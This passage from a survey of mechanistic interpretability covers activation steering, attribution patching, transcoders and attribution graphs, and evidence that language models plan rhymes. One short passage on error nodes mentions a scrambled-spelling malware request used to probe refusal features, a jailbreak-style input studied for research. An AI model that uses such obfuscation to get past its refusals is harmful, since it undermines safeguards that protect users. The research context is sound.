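where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average activations on two kinds of prompt and $m$ sets the strength. They add the vector at a single token with $m = 1.5$, because values slightly above 1 gave more consistent results. Directional ablation instead removes whatever the activation contains along a direction, with the same projection that amnesic probing uses. Roughly speaking, steering tests whether adding the direction is enough to cause a behaviour, and directional ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on it.

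Changing a behaviour by steering does not show that the model normally produces it that way. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026, *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*) steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and its average sycophancy score fell from 80.2 to 38.7. They then compared runs in which the instructions asked for sycophantic or non-sycophantic answers. Swapping only the component of the activations along the steering direction explained less than a third of the difference in behaviour. The direction controls sycophancy well, but most of the difference between the runs must come from elsewhere in the activations.

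### Attribution patching

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component, which is slow in a large model. Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, a blog post, introduced an estimate that covers all of them at once. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the formula as

$$\hat{e}_c = \left(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\right)^{\top} \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial a_c}$$

Here $x$ is the clean prompt, $x'$ the corrupted one, $a_c$ the activation of component $c$, and $L$ the metric. The difference in brackets is how far a patch would move the activation. The gradient, computed on the clean run, measures how much the metric changes per unit of movement. One backward pass gives the gradients for every component, so estimating all their effects takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same idea to the connections between components.

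The estimate assumes that the metric changes linearly with the activation, and it can be badly wrong when it doesn't. Suppose a component's activation $a$ affects the metric as $\min(a, 1)$, with $a = 3$ in the clean run and $a = 0$ in the corrupted run. Patching the corrupted activation into the clean run lowers the metric by 1. But the metric is flat at $a = 3$, so the gradient and the estimated effect are both zero.

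EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. In the version that *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses, the score for a component is

$$\hat{e}_c^{\,\text{IG}} = \left(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\right)^{\top} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\!\left(z' + \frac{k-0.5}{m}(z - z')\right)}{\partial a_c}$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts and $m$ is now the number of points. In the example above, if $a$ rises evenly along the way, three points give gradients of 1, 0 and 0 at $a$ = 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. Their average is 1/3, and multiplying by the change of −3 gives −1, the correct effect. The price is $m$ gradient computations instead of one. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, recommends EAP-IG as its default, and Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu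 use it to look for a refusal circuit.

EAP-IG is still an approximation, and its results can depend heavily on the settings. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that, in a test on a Llama model, changing the replacement value and how scores were combined across prompts gave an almost entirely different circuit. Its overlap with a reference circuit was 0.086, where 1 means identical. It makes sense to use these scores to choose candidates and then patch those exactly.

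Attribution patching estimates the effect of swapping activations in the original model, and it needs a corrupted prompt to swap from. Despite the similar name, it does not produce an attribution graph, which describes a replacement model and needs only one prompt.

### Unnatural activations and dormant pathways

A patch can create an activation that the model would never produce on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. Suppose the natural activations for some concept fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. Patching the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ into $(r, 0)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is about $1.41r$ from the origin and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues found that several common methods, including difference-in-means patching and reconstruction by sparse autoencoders,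 produce activations that diverge from the natural ones.

Patched activations can differ from those the model produces naturally. The difference is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it is a problem if it triggers a computation that never happens on ordinary inputs. For methods that learn which directions to swap, Grant and colleagues add a training penalty that keeps patched activations closer to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this did not reduce the intervention's accuracy. With other methods, researchers can at least use closely matched prompts and moderate steering strengths.

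Patching only part of an activation can make a direction look like the model's representation of a feature when the model never uses it that way, as Makelov and colleagues demonstrated in 2023. For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for "he" and −1 for "she", but later layers ignore it. Later layers do respond to the second, but it is always 0 without patching. Patching only the component along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ from a "he" prompt into a "she" prompt changes the activation from $(-1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$. The second coordinate is now active and can change the answer, so the diagonal looks like the model's representation of gender. Patching the whole activation is a useful check because it would give $(1, 0)$ and leave the answer unchanged.

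Researchers have disputed how often this illusion occurs in practice. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied it by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, but unusual activations could trigger them. When Liu and Chen trained a direction to flip the model's choice between "he" and "she", between 81% and 100% of the successful swaps relied on a planted pathway, as long as the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. Measuring how far the patched activation lay from natural ones did not help identify these misleading successes, and the simplest distance measures did worse than chance on this task.

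A better test was to limit every later neuron to its range on ordinary prompts with the same answer and measure how much of the effect disappeared. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 1.00 for pathways that pushed neurons out of range, but it was much less reliable when only the combination of neuron values was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a grammar task when the search for a direction had to avoid the one the model most plausibly uses. The illusion therefore seems to be a danger mainly for directions that a researcher has optimised to produce a result.

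### Self-repair

Ablating an important component sometimes has surprisingly little effect, because later components make up for part of the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model on factual prompts. They measured how much each layer directly added to the logit of the model's top answer, then replaced one attention layer's output with outputs from other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer's contribution rose substantially, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the compensation made up for about 70% of the loss, so an ablation that appears to lower the logit by 0.3 might have removed a contribution of 1.

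Ablating several components together can reveal backup components. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted the name movers in GPT-2 small, the effect of another head rose from 0.05 to 0.31. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks heads by how much their importance grows once the primary heads are gone. This method identified the eight documented backup heads in this circuit with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.60 for ablating heads one at a time.

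Some of this may not be repair. Ahmad and colleagues argue that many backups oppose the main component all along, rather than switching on after damage, so removing the component also removes the cause of their opposition. If a backup switched on after damage, its contribution should stay flat and then jump once enough of the signal is gone. Instead, contributions changed nearly in a straight line as they varied the signal in four instruction-tuned models. Of 81 downstream components, 52 opposed the main signal in this way and 16 reinforced it. This is good evidence for true-or-false judgements, which they tested most thoroughly, but it does not establish that the attention layers in McGrath and colleagues' model work the same way.

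### Locating a fact and editing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that causal tracing results did not predict which layer was best to edit to change a fact. Earlier tracing results had pointed to the middle MLP layers as the place where models recall facts, which suggested that these would be the best layers to edit.

This can happen because patching changes an activation in one run, while editing changes the weights that compute it. *Weight Patching* (2026) notes that activation patching finds where information takes effect, which may be a point that only collects or routes it, and proposes replacing weights instead of activations to find the source. An edit away from that point can also succeed by writing a new answer into the residual stream that overrides the old one. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) uses EAP-IG to find a whole circuit to edit instead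 of a single layer. With either method, someone who wants to change a fact should test the edit itself, on paraphrases of the fact and on unrelated facts that should stay the same.

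## What does an attribution graph show?

An attribution graph traces one output token on one prompt back to the features that contributed to it, then to the features that contributed to those, and so on to the words of the prompt. Unlike path patching, it doesn't require the researcher to already suspect a particular route through the model. However, Ameisen and colleagues trace a substitute model, in which more interpretable components replace the MLPs, so a path in the graph is a hypothesis that still needs testing in the original model.

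### Transcoders

To trace how one feature affects another, a researcher has to get past the MLPs between them. SAE features don't help much with this, because they describe the activations at one point and leave the nonlinear computation of the next MLP as it was. A transcoder imitates the computation. It reads the MLP's input $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ and learns to predict the MLP's output $m_\ell$ from a sparse list of features. In the version that Hanna and Ameisen use, each MLP has its own transcoder:

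$$z_\ell = f(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell} h_\ell + b_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{m}_\ell = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell} z_\ell + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}$$

These equations are the same as an SAE's, but the target is different. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which determines what it responds to, and a decoder vector (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which it writes to the residual stream. The function $f$ is often a JumpReLU, which sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. Training penalises the prediction error and the number and strength of active features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) compared transcoders with SAEs in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and found transcoders at least as sparse, interpretable and faithful to the original model.

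With one transcoder per layer, the same concept tends to appear again and again. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven steps that consisted entirely of Copenhagen features. They therefore prefer a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a feature reads from one layer but can write to that layer and every later one. The predicted output of layer $\ell$ is then a sum over all the layers up to it:

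$$\hat{m}_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell} z_k + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}$$

In the CLT graph for Copenhagen, a few features in the first layer replaced the whole chain. Shorter paths make a graph easier to read, but they may well leave out intermediate steps that the original model computed.

### A replacement model for one prompt

Swapping all of a model's MLPs for transcoders gives the replacement model. On its own, the replacement model is not very accurate, partly because an error in one layer changes the input to all later layers. Ameisen and colleagues built one with 10 million features for a small 18-layer research model. It predicted the same next token as the original on half of a varied set of prompts, which excluded the easiest ones, where the original was more than 80% confident.

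For any single prompt, however, researchers can correct the errors exactly. They run the original model, compute the difference $m_\ell - \hat{m}_\ell$ at every layer and position, and add it back as a constant. Each constant becomes an error node in the graph. These corrections are substantial, since even the largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features, left a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%.

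The researcher also freezes two things at their values from the original run: the attention patterns, which are how much each head takes from each earlier position, and the normalisation factors, which are the numbers the model divides the residual stream by to control its size. One feature then affects the next only through addition and multiplication by fixed numbers, so the influence between them is linear.

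This local replacement model reproduces every activation and output of the original model on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way. They can respond differently if someone changes an activation.

### Nodes and edges

The nodes of the graph are the token embeddings of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the likeliest output tokens. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

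$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is how much one unit of that activation adds to the target. For two features in a CLT,

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(d_s^{\,\ell}\right)^{\top} J_{\ell}\, e_t$$

Here $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the source's decoder vector for layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. $J_\ell$ is the fixed linear map between them, which includes every route through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. If both features are at the same position and no attention head is involved, the weight is essentially the dot product of the source's output and the target's encoder vector.

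The weights on the edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold. These direct effects are exact, whereas attribution patching estimates an effect from a gradient. However, Hanna and Ameisen point out that the direct effects are exact only for the given attention patterns and normalisation.

In an invented example, a "Texas" feature has three inputs. One source feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.2, so its edge is 0.6. Another has an activation of 1.5 and a weight of 0.6, so its edge is 0.9. An error node contributes 0.5. The total is 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.5 = 2.0, and the quarter that comes from the error node is unexplained. Whether this matters depends on the feature's threshold. If the threshold is 1, the two source features would have activated "Texas" without the error node. If it is 1.8, their combined 1.5 would have been too low, and the graph cannot explain why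 "Texas" is active, because error nodes have no inputs to trace.

### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges. To decide what to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the inputs of each node so that they sum to 1. The inputs of the invented feature become 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25. The strength of a longer path is the product of its edges. If the second source gets 40% of its own input from the word "Dallas", the path from "Dallas" through that source to "Texas" has a strength of 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18. With all the rescaled edges in a matrix $N$, the total influence over paths of every length is

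$$N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

The default setting keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the influence that remains. This leaves roughly a tenth of the nodes and one in five hundred edges. Influence is calculated from absolute values, so an edge that suppresses a feature counts as much as one that activates it. A node with a high influence score is therefore heavily involved, but it may not favour the answer.

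Two scores measure how much of a graph the features explain. Completeness is the share of the inputs to all nodes that comes from features or tokens instead of error nodes, weighted by each node's influence. Replacement is the share of the prompt's influence on the output that passes only through features. Replacement is stricter because a path with any error node doesn't count. On a prompt about patent examiners, a CLT graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, and a graph from per-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37.

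A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes. To interpret them, a researcher labels each feature based on the texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes, then groups features that do the same job on this prompt into a supernode. For example, the research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three of its features respond to the word "digital" in different spellings and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this answer, so the researcher groups the three together. No automatic method that Ameisen and colleagues tried could produce all the groupings they needed.

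### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues found two main routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which promote a group of features labelled "say Austin". Features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which also promote "say Austin". They also report a shortcut alongside the two-step route through "Texas".

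They then tested the routes in the original model by inhibiting one group of features at a time. To inhibit a group, they set its features to a negative multiple of their usual activation. Inhibiting "Dallas" lowered "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model answered with other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" lowered "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model continued with something other than a capital.

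For the swap, they made a second graph with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found the features for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". The swap changed only the state and left "Dallas" in the prompt, so it is much better evidence that the model uses the state to find the capital than patching in "Oakland" is. Similar swaps with places that are not US states also worked, though some needed stronger activations.

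A drawback of these tests is that they set features to negative multiples of their original activations. Setting the features to zero often changed the output too little, probably because the features capture only part of the mechanism, so Ameisen and colleagues chose the strengths by trial and error. Features never naturally have activations far below zero, so these interventions risk unnatural effects, as any strong steering does.

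### Which interventions are informative?

Suppose a graph has a path from feature A through feature B to the output token. If a researcher inhibits A and B's activation falls, the drop often follows from arithmetic alone, so it may not confirm the path. The edge from A to B is the product of A's activation, the vector A writes and the encoder vector B reads with. Inhibiting A changes what it writes by a known amount, and the researcher then measures B with the same encoder vector. If attention stays frozen and nothing else between the two features can react, B has to fall by the amount in the graph.

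A CLT feature writes to many layers, and simply adding the change at each of them could count its effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues instead choose a range of layers, compute the changed MLP outputs in advance and hold them fixed throughout the range, so nothing else there can react. The original MLPs respond normally only after the last layer of the range. If C comes after the range, checking whether it falls therefore tests whether the path from B to C exists in the original model or only in the replacement model.

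Lindsey and colleagues regard effects on the model's output as the most important validation. This seems right, because an output such as "Sacramento" needs no interpretation and does not depend on which features the researchers choose to measure. Lindsey and colleagues also fixed their labels and groups before they ran the interventions, so they could not fit the labels to the results. In their methods paper, however, Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect, which makes success more likely.

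A model's outputs after an intervention can also show the limits of an explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 with one group of features for the last digit and another for the approximate size. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was still right, and the last digit matched 9 + 9. Suppressing the 9 should then have given 92, matching 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. These results are consistent with two separate routes, but not with the model simply using the remaining digit twice.

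More systematic checks gave mixed results. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating it. The same change in both models had similar effects one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The disagreement grew considerably over further layers, so short paths in a graph are more trustworthy than long ones.

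Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, let attention respond freely during their interventions on Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model. For all 2,450 pairs of different states, they suppressed the features for one state's answer and amplified those for the other's. The model switched to the intended capital in 72.8% of cases, against 0.7% for random features from the same layers. In three other domains, such as book authorship, between 19% and 78% of the swaps worked. A swap counted as a success if it worked with any of seven combinations of city, state and capital features, including the capital's features alone. The results are therefore good evidence that the labels are meaningful, but weaker evidence that the model identifies the state as an intermediate step.

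### What a graph leaves out

Attribution graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are among these successes. Even those examples capture only a small fraction of what the model computes. We can use a graph to establish that a mechanism exists in a particular case, but we cannot tell from a collection of graphs how common the mechanism is.

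An attribution graph shows what information attention moves but not why the model moves it. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally" because an attention head attends to the token that followed the earlier "Aunt". The graph has edges from "Sally" to the output but doesn't show the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call the graphs essentially useless in many such cases.

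They also sketched a remedy. How strongly position $i$ attends to position $j$ depends on a product of the two activation vectors. If both vectors are sums of features, as in the picture of features as directions, the score splits into pairs:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \sum_{m,n} f_m^{(i)} f_n^{(j)} \left(w_m^{\top} W_{QK}\, w_n\right)$$

where $f_m^{(i)}$ is the strength of feature $m$ at position $i$, $w_m$ is its direction, and the matrix $W_{QK}$ belongs to the attention head. For "Aunt Sally", one large term might pair "this token is Aunt" with "the previous token was Aunt". The difficulty is the number of terms, since a hundred active features at each position give 10,000 pairs for a single head. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a method of this kind and added the results to attribution graphs.

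In 2026, *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* still described a lack of tools for understanding why a model attends to a particular token, and proposed finding a few interpretable directions for each attention head. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced an interactive tool for studying individual heads. Researchers who build a graph with the standard method still have to check by other means whether the computation they care about happened in attention.

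An attribution graph includes only active features. If a feature is inactive because others suppress it, the graph omits it, even when its inactivity explains the answer. For example, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress a group of "can't answer" features. Researchers can find such suppressed features by comparing two similar prompts and including any feature active on either, but this requires some idea of what to compare. That gives up part of the method's main advantage, which is that researchers don't need a hypothesis in advance.

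**Error nodes.** The CLT is least accurate on text unlike its training data. Ameisen and colleagues tested a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitalization, which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the input to the refusal features came from. This makes jailbreaks harder to study with attribution graphs, since many rely on strange text.

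Reading one graph by hand takes an experienced researcher about two hours, according to Birardi and Paulo. Researchers can also mislabel the features in a graph. When Ameisen and colleagues checked their addition features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, they found numerous mistakes in labels based on example texts. For instance, they had labeled a feature for "6 + 9" as one for any sum ending in 5. Addition is unusually easy to check this way, but nobody can list every input that activates a feature for harmful requests.

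Features can also be narrower than their labels suggest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. A group called "say during" on one prompt may therefore share few features with a group of the same name on another, which makes it hard to tell whether the model uses the same mechanism on both.

### Paths that exist only in the replacement model

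A transcoder can predict an MLP's output accurately and still compute it in a different way, a problem Ameisen and colleagues call mechanistic unfaithfulness. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a simple example. A one-layer network computes the absolute value of each of its inputs separately, as $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. A transcoder trained on it normally learns these two terms for each input. But when 5% of the training data consisted of one repeated example, with the first three inputs at 1 and all the others at 0, the transcoder learned a feature for that example, which the network doesn't have. Transcoders are trained to keep few features active, and this one feature could replace three.

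Olah removed the special feature by also penalising differences in how the two networks respond to small changes in the input. He describes the note as preliminary and does not expect a perfect match in real models, where superposition blurs these responses. A per-layer transcoder can also stray only so far from the original, because it has to match the original after every layer.

A CLT has more freedom. According to *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper from 2026, its training rewards it for turning several steps into one. The reason lies in the penalty on active features. In the version of Ameisen and colleagues, a feature with activation $a$ costs

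$$\lambda \tanh\left(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec}} \rVert\, a\right)$$

where $\lVert W_{\text{dec}} \rVert$ is the length of all its decoder vectors joined end to end, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants. Suppose each decoder vector has length 1. A feature that writes to four layers has a joined length of $\sqrt{4} = 2$, while four separate features, one in each layer, have lengths that add up to 4. An early feature that writes the later results directly is therefore cheaper than a chain of features that works them out.

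The paper demonstrates this on a hand-built network with two layers. The first layer computes whether input $a$ differs from $b$ and whether $c$ differs from $d$, and the second computes whether both are true. With a strong enough penalty, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reproduced every output perfectly with no active features in the second layer, because it had learned a lookup table from inputs to final answers. Per-layer transcoders recovered the second step.

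The evidence from real models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, a CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma-2-2B, the graphs from the two types differed on how the model continues a standard software licence with the word "sell". The per-layer graph included features for lists of present-tense verbs, and steering against them changed the answer to "selling". The CLT graph had no equivalent features, and the answer looked purely memorised. The true mechanism is unknown, so the CLT graph may be right, but this is less plausible because the verb features affected the answer both here and in an invented licence.

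If the aim is prediction, a shorter account can be reasonable as long as it predicts what the model does, including on unusual inputs, which the toy example did not test. It does not help someone who wants to know whether the model goes through an intermediate step. Ameisen and colleagues had acknowledged this trade-off. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the CLT graph did not show.

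If CLTs tend to drop intermediate steps, a graph without such a step is weak evidence that the model has none. The Texas step in the Dallas graph appeared despite this bias, and the swap to California independently supports it. Hanna and Ameisen's results on Qwen-3 models use per-layer transcoders, so they avoid this problem but not the one Olah describes.

### Tools and costs

In 2025, hardly anyone outside Anthropic could make these graphs until Anthropic released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski had developed as fellows there. The library computes and displays the graph for any model that already has transcoders, and lets users label it and set features to chosen values. The website Neuronpedia offers graphs for several open models without programming.

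Training the transcoders still takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that a CLT with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would take about 210 hours on an H100 GPU, and one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter model would take 3,844 hours. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) published a library for training CLTs and used it to train one for Llama-3.2-1B with about a million features in total. This took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU hours. Compression reduced the stored activations from about 20 terabytes to 4. The resulting graphs scored about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness, but the library still freezes attention.

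A CLT also fits only the model version it was trained on. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edited single facts in Gemma-2-2B, for example moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and kept the old CLT. The replacement score typically fell by about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact but hardly moved on related prompts about other facts. Training the CLT further on ordinary text did not restore the score. Anyone comparing a model before and after retraining should therefore check these scores first.

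Automated labelling has made some progress. For each graph, Birardi and Paulo have a language model write a few short test prompts about the concepts involved. Fixed rules then sort the features by the words they are active on in these prompts. A feature active on "is" in the Dallas prompt could respond to that word or help produce the next one. If it is active on "is", "the" and "as" in other prompts, always just before "capital", it is probably a "say capital" feature.

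On their Dallas graph for Gemma-2-2B, the rules placed 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, with a replacement score of 0.53. The human-labelled graph on Neuronpedia used 21 features in five groups and scored 0.30. In swaps from the other 49 states to Texas, the automatic groups produced "Austin" 40 times and the human groups 38 times. Both tests used automatic groups for the other 49 states, which had no human labels. The rules therefore do about as well as people here, and are much faster. Friedman and Song describe other methods that use a language model to group or name the features, and warn that such descriptions sometimes fail when one intervenes on the features.

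### Circuits made of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) questions the assumption that neurons are too tangled to use and so need replacing. Earlier comparisons used the output of the MLP, after its last step has mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations before that step and needed about a hundredth as many units for the same result. They closed most of the remaining gap to SAEs by changing how they scored each neuron's importance. Their method holds the nonlinear parts of the model fixed, as an attribution graph does, and needs one backward pass.

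The main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, such as "are" after "The parents". When about 200 neurons were left intact and all the others were set to their average values, the model preferred the right verb almost as strongly as before. Setting those 200 to their averages instead removed nearly all the preference. In the instruction-tuned version of the model, the same approach found small groups of neurons that link a city to its state, and steering them changed which capital the model named.

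Neurons need no training and leave no error nodes, and a circuit made of them cannot contain a feature that is only an artifact of a transcoder. The method still holds attention fixed when it scores the neurons, although the final tests run on the original model. The circuit may also be hard to interpret, because even a small one can consist of neurons that each do several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues found that both types of transcoder scored better than neurons on every measure they used, including how well language models could interpret the units. They compared transcoders with neurons above an activation threshold. This does not contradict the finding of Arora and colleagues, who compared neurons with SAEs and asked how few units suffice.

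The neuron results are most useful as a check on the transcoder results. The step from city to state appears with two kinds of unit, in two models, and in both cases intervening on it changed the capital the model named.

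## Do models choose a rhyme before writing the line?

The first line of a rhyming couplet determines the sound on which the second line has to end, but not the word. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the second line could end with "rabbit" or "habit". A model could improvise the ending when it gets there, or it could settle on a sound, or even a word, before the line begins. Researchers have looked for signs of such planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku and in open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Their measurements agree more than their conclusions, which range from planning in every model tested to no planning at all.

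### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen say a model plans forward only if it has a representation that causes it to produce a specific word or concept at least two tokens later. Maar and colleagues also accept a representation of a property of the later word, such as its rhyme sound. In backward planning, the representation shapes the words in between. This succeeds only if those words make the planned ending more likely, so it is not enough for an intervention to change them.

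In a couplet, the position of a rhyme's representation affects how much it reveals about planning. The last word of the first line has the rhyme sound, and even a model that improvises needs that sound to find a rhyme. Changing the activations at that word should therefore change the rhyme whether or not the model plans. The newline token after the first line is more informative because it has no sound of its own. If activations there affect the rhyme, the model must have moved information about the rhyme to that position before writing the second line. Even then, the model might only store the sound until it reaches the last word of the second line, which would be forward planning in the looser sense without any backward planning.

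### "Rabbit" at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to trace the "rabbit" at the end of Claude 3.5 Haiku's couplet back to the line break, though they had expected to find improvisation. Features active on "it" fed features for the rhyme sound, which fed features for "rabbit" and "habit". The features for both words were active on the line break, before the model began the second line, and they promoted "say rabbit" features at the end of that line.

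To test this in the original model, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated a feature for "green" from another poem. They repeated the intervention at one token after another, and it changed the probability of the last word only when applied at the line break.

The planned word also influenced the words before it. The clearest example of this backward planning in the couplet experiments is the word "like". In its graph, the same "rabbit" features promoted a group of features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, which were already active before they intervened, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", a line that has no comparison and suits the alternative ending.

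They also injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, the model originally followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit", neither of which rhymes with "light". The model can evidently write toward a word represented at the line break, even when that breaks the rhyme, but the 70% does not measure how often it plans on its own.

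Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned rhyme words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Their cross-layer transcoder may lack features for some words, or the model may not always plan. The model and the transcoder are both proprietary, so other researchers could not repeat the experiment and had to look for the same mechanism in open models.

### Steering the rhyme in open models

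Maar and colleagues used a much simpler method, which let them study 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme sounds. For a pair of sounds such as "-ing" and "-ight", they computed the difference between the model's mean activations on the two kinds of line, then used it to steer the model at a single token. They tried both the last word of the first line and the line break, and kept whichever position and layer worked best.

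Steering at the last word worked in every model. The steered models produced the new rhyme about as often as they had produced the correct rhyme without steering, except for two of the models that were worst at rhyming. Maar and colleagues take this as evidence of forward planning in all 23 models. But the result doesn't establish planning, because a model that looks back at the last word only when it needs a rhyme would react the same way.

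Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The effect appeared in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of these models, so instruction tuning does not create it. Sparse autoencoder features showed a similar difference between models. In Gemma2 9B, a feature active on words rhyming with "night" was also active on the line break after the first line, where the model still has a rhyme to write, but not on the line break after the second. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B was active on the words but not on the line breaks.

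At the line break, these two Gemma models seem to represent mostly a rhyme sound. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer them toward one of two rhyming words, "light" or "night", the probability of the target word changed by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B. Steering between rhyme sounds had a stronger effect. The researchers suggest that planning for a specific word may emerge only in larger models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku.

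Hanna and Ameisen steered individual features instead of averages. In Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, they suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strongly activated those from another couplet. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a fair rate given that the 14B model rhymed correctly in only about 60% of couplets without steering. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models plan forward, but they changed features at the end of the first line, where a model that improvised its rhyme would also get the sound.

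### Do the words in between lead up to the rhyme?

The regeneration test of Maar and colleagues measures backward planning from the text itself. They took second lines that a model had written and removed both the last word and the first line, so that nothing indicated a rhyme. The model then filled in the missing word. For example, a model that had written "And stood for years, enduring every trick" after a line ending in "brick" would see only "And stood for years, enduring every". If it chooses a word that rhymes with "brick" more often than chance, the earlier words in the line must favour such an ending. Maar and colleagues defined chance as the average rate at which the regenerated words belonged to the other rhyme sounds.

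All the models scored above chance. Theme could explain part of this, because a first line that ends in "night" is probably about darkness, and a second line on the same subject may suit "light" without any planning. Maar and colleagues therefore also tested lines written under steering toward a target sound that differed from the first line's. The regenerated words matched the target sound nearly as often as they had matched the original sound without steering, which makes theme a much less likely explanation. In one example from Gemma2 9B, steering changed the second line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

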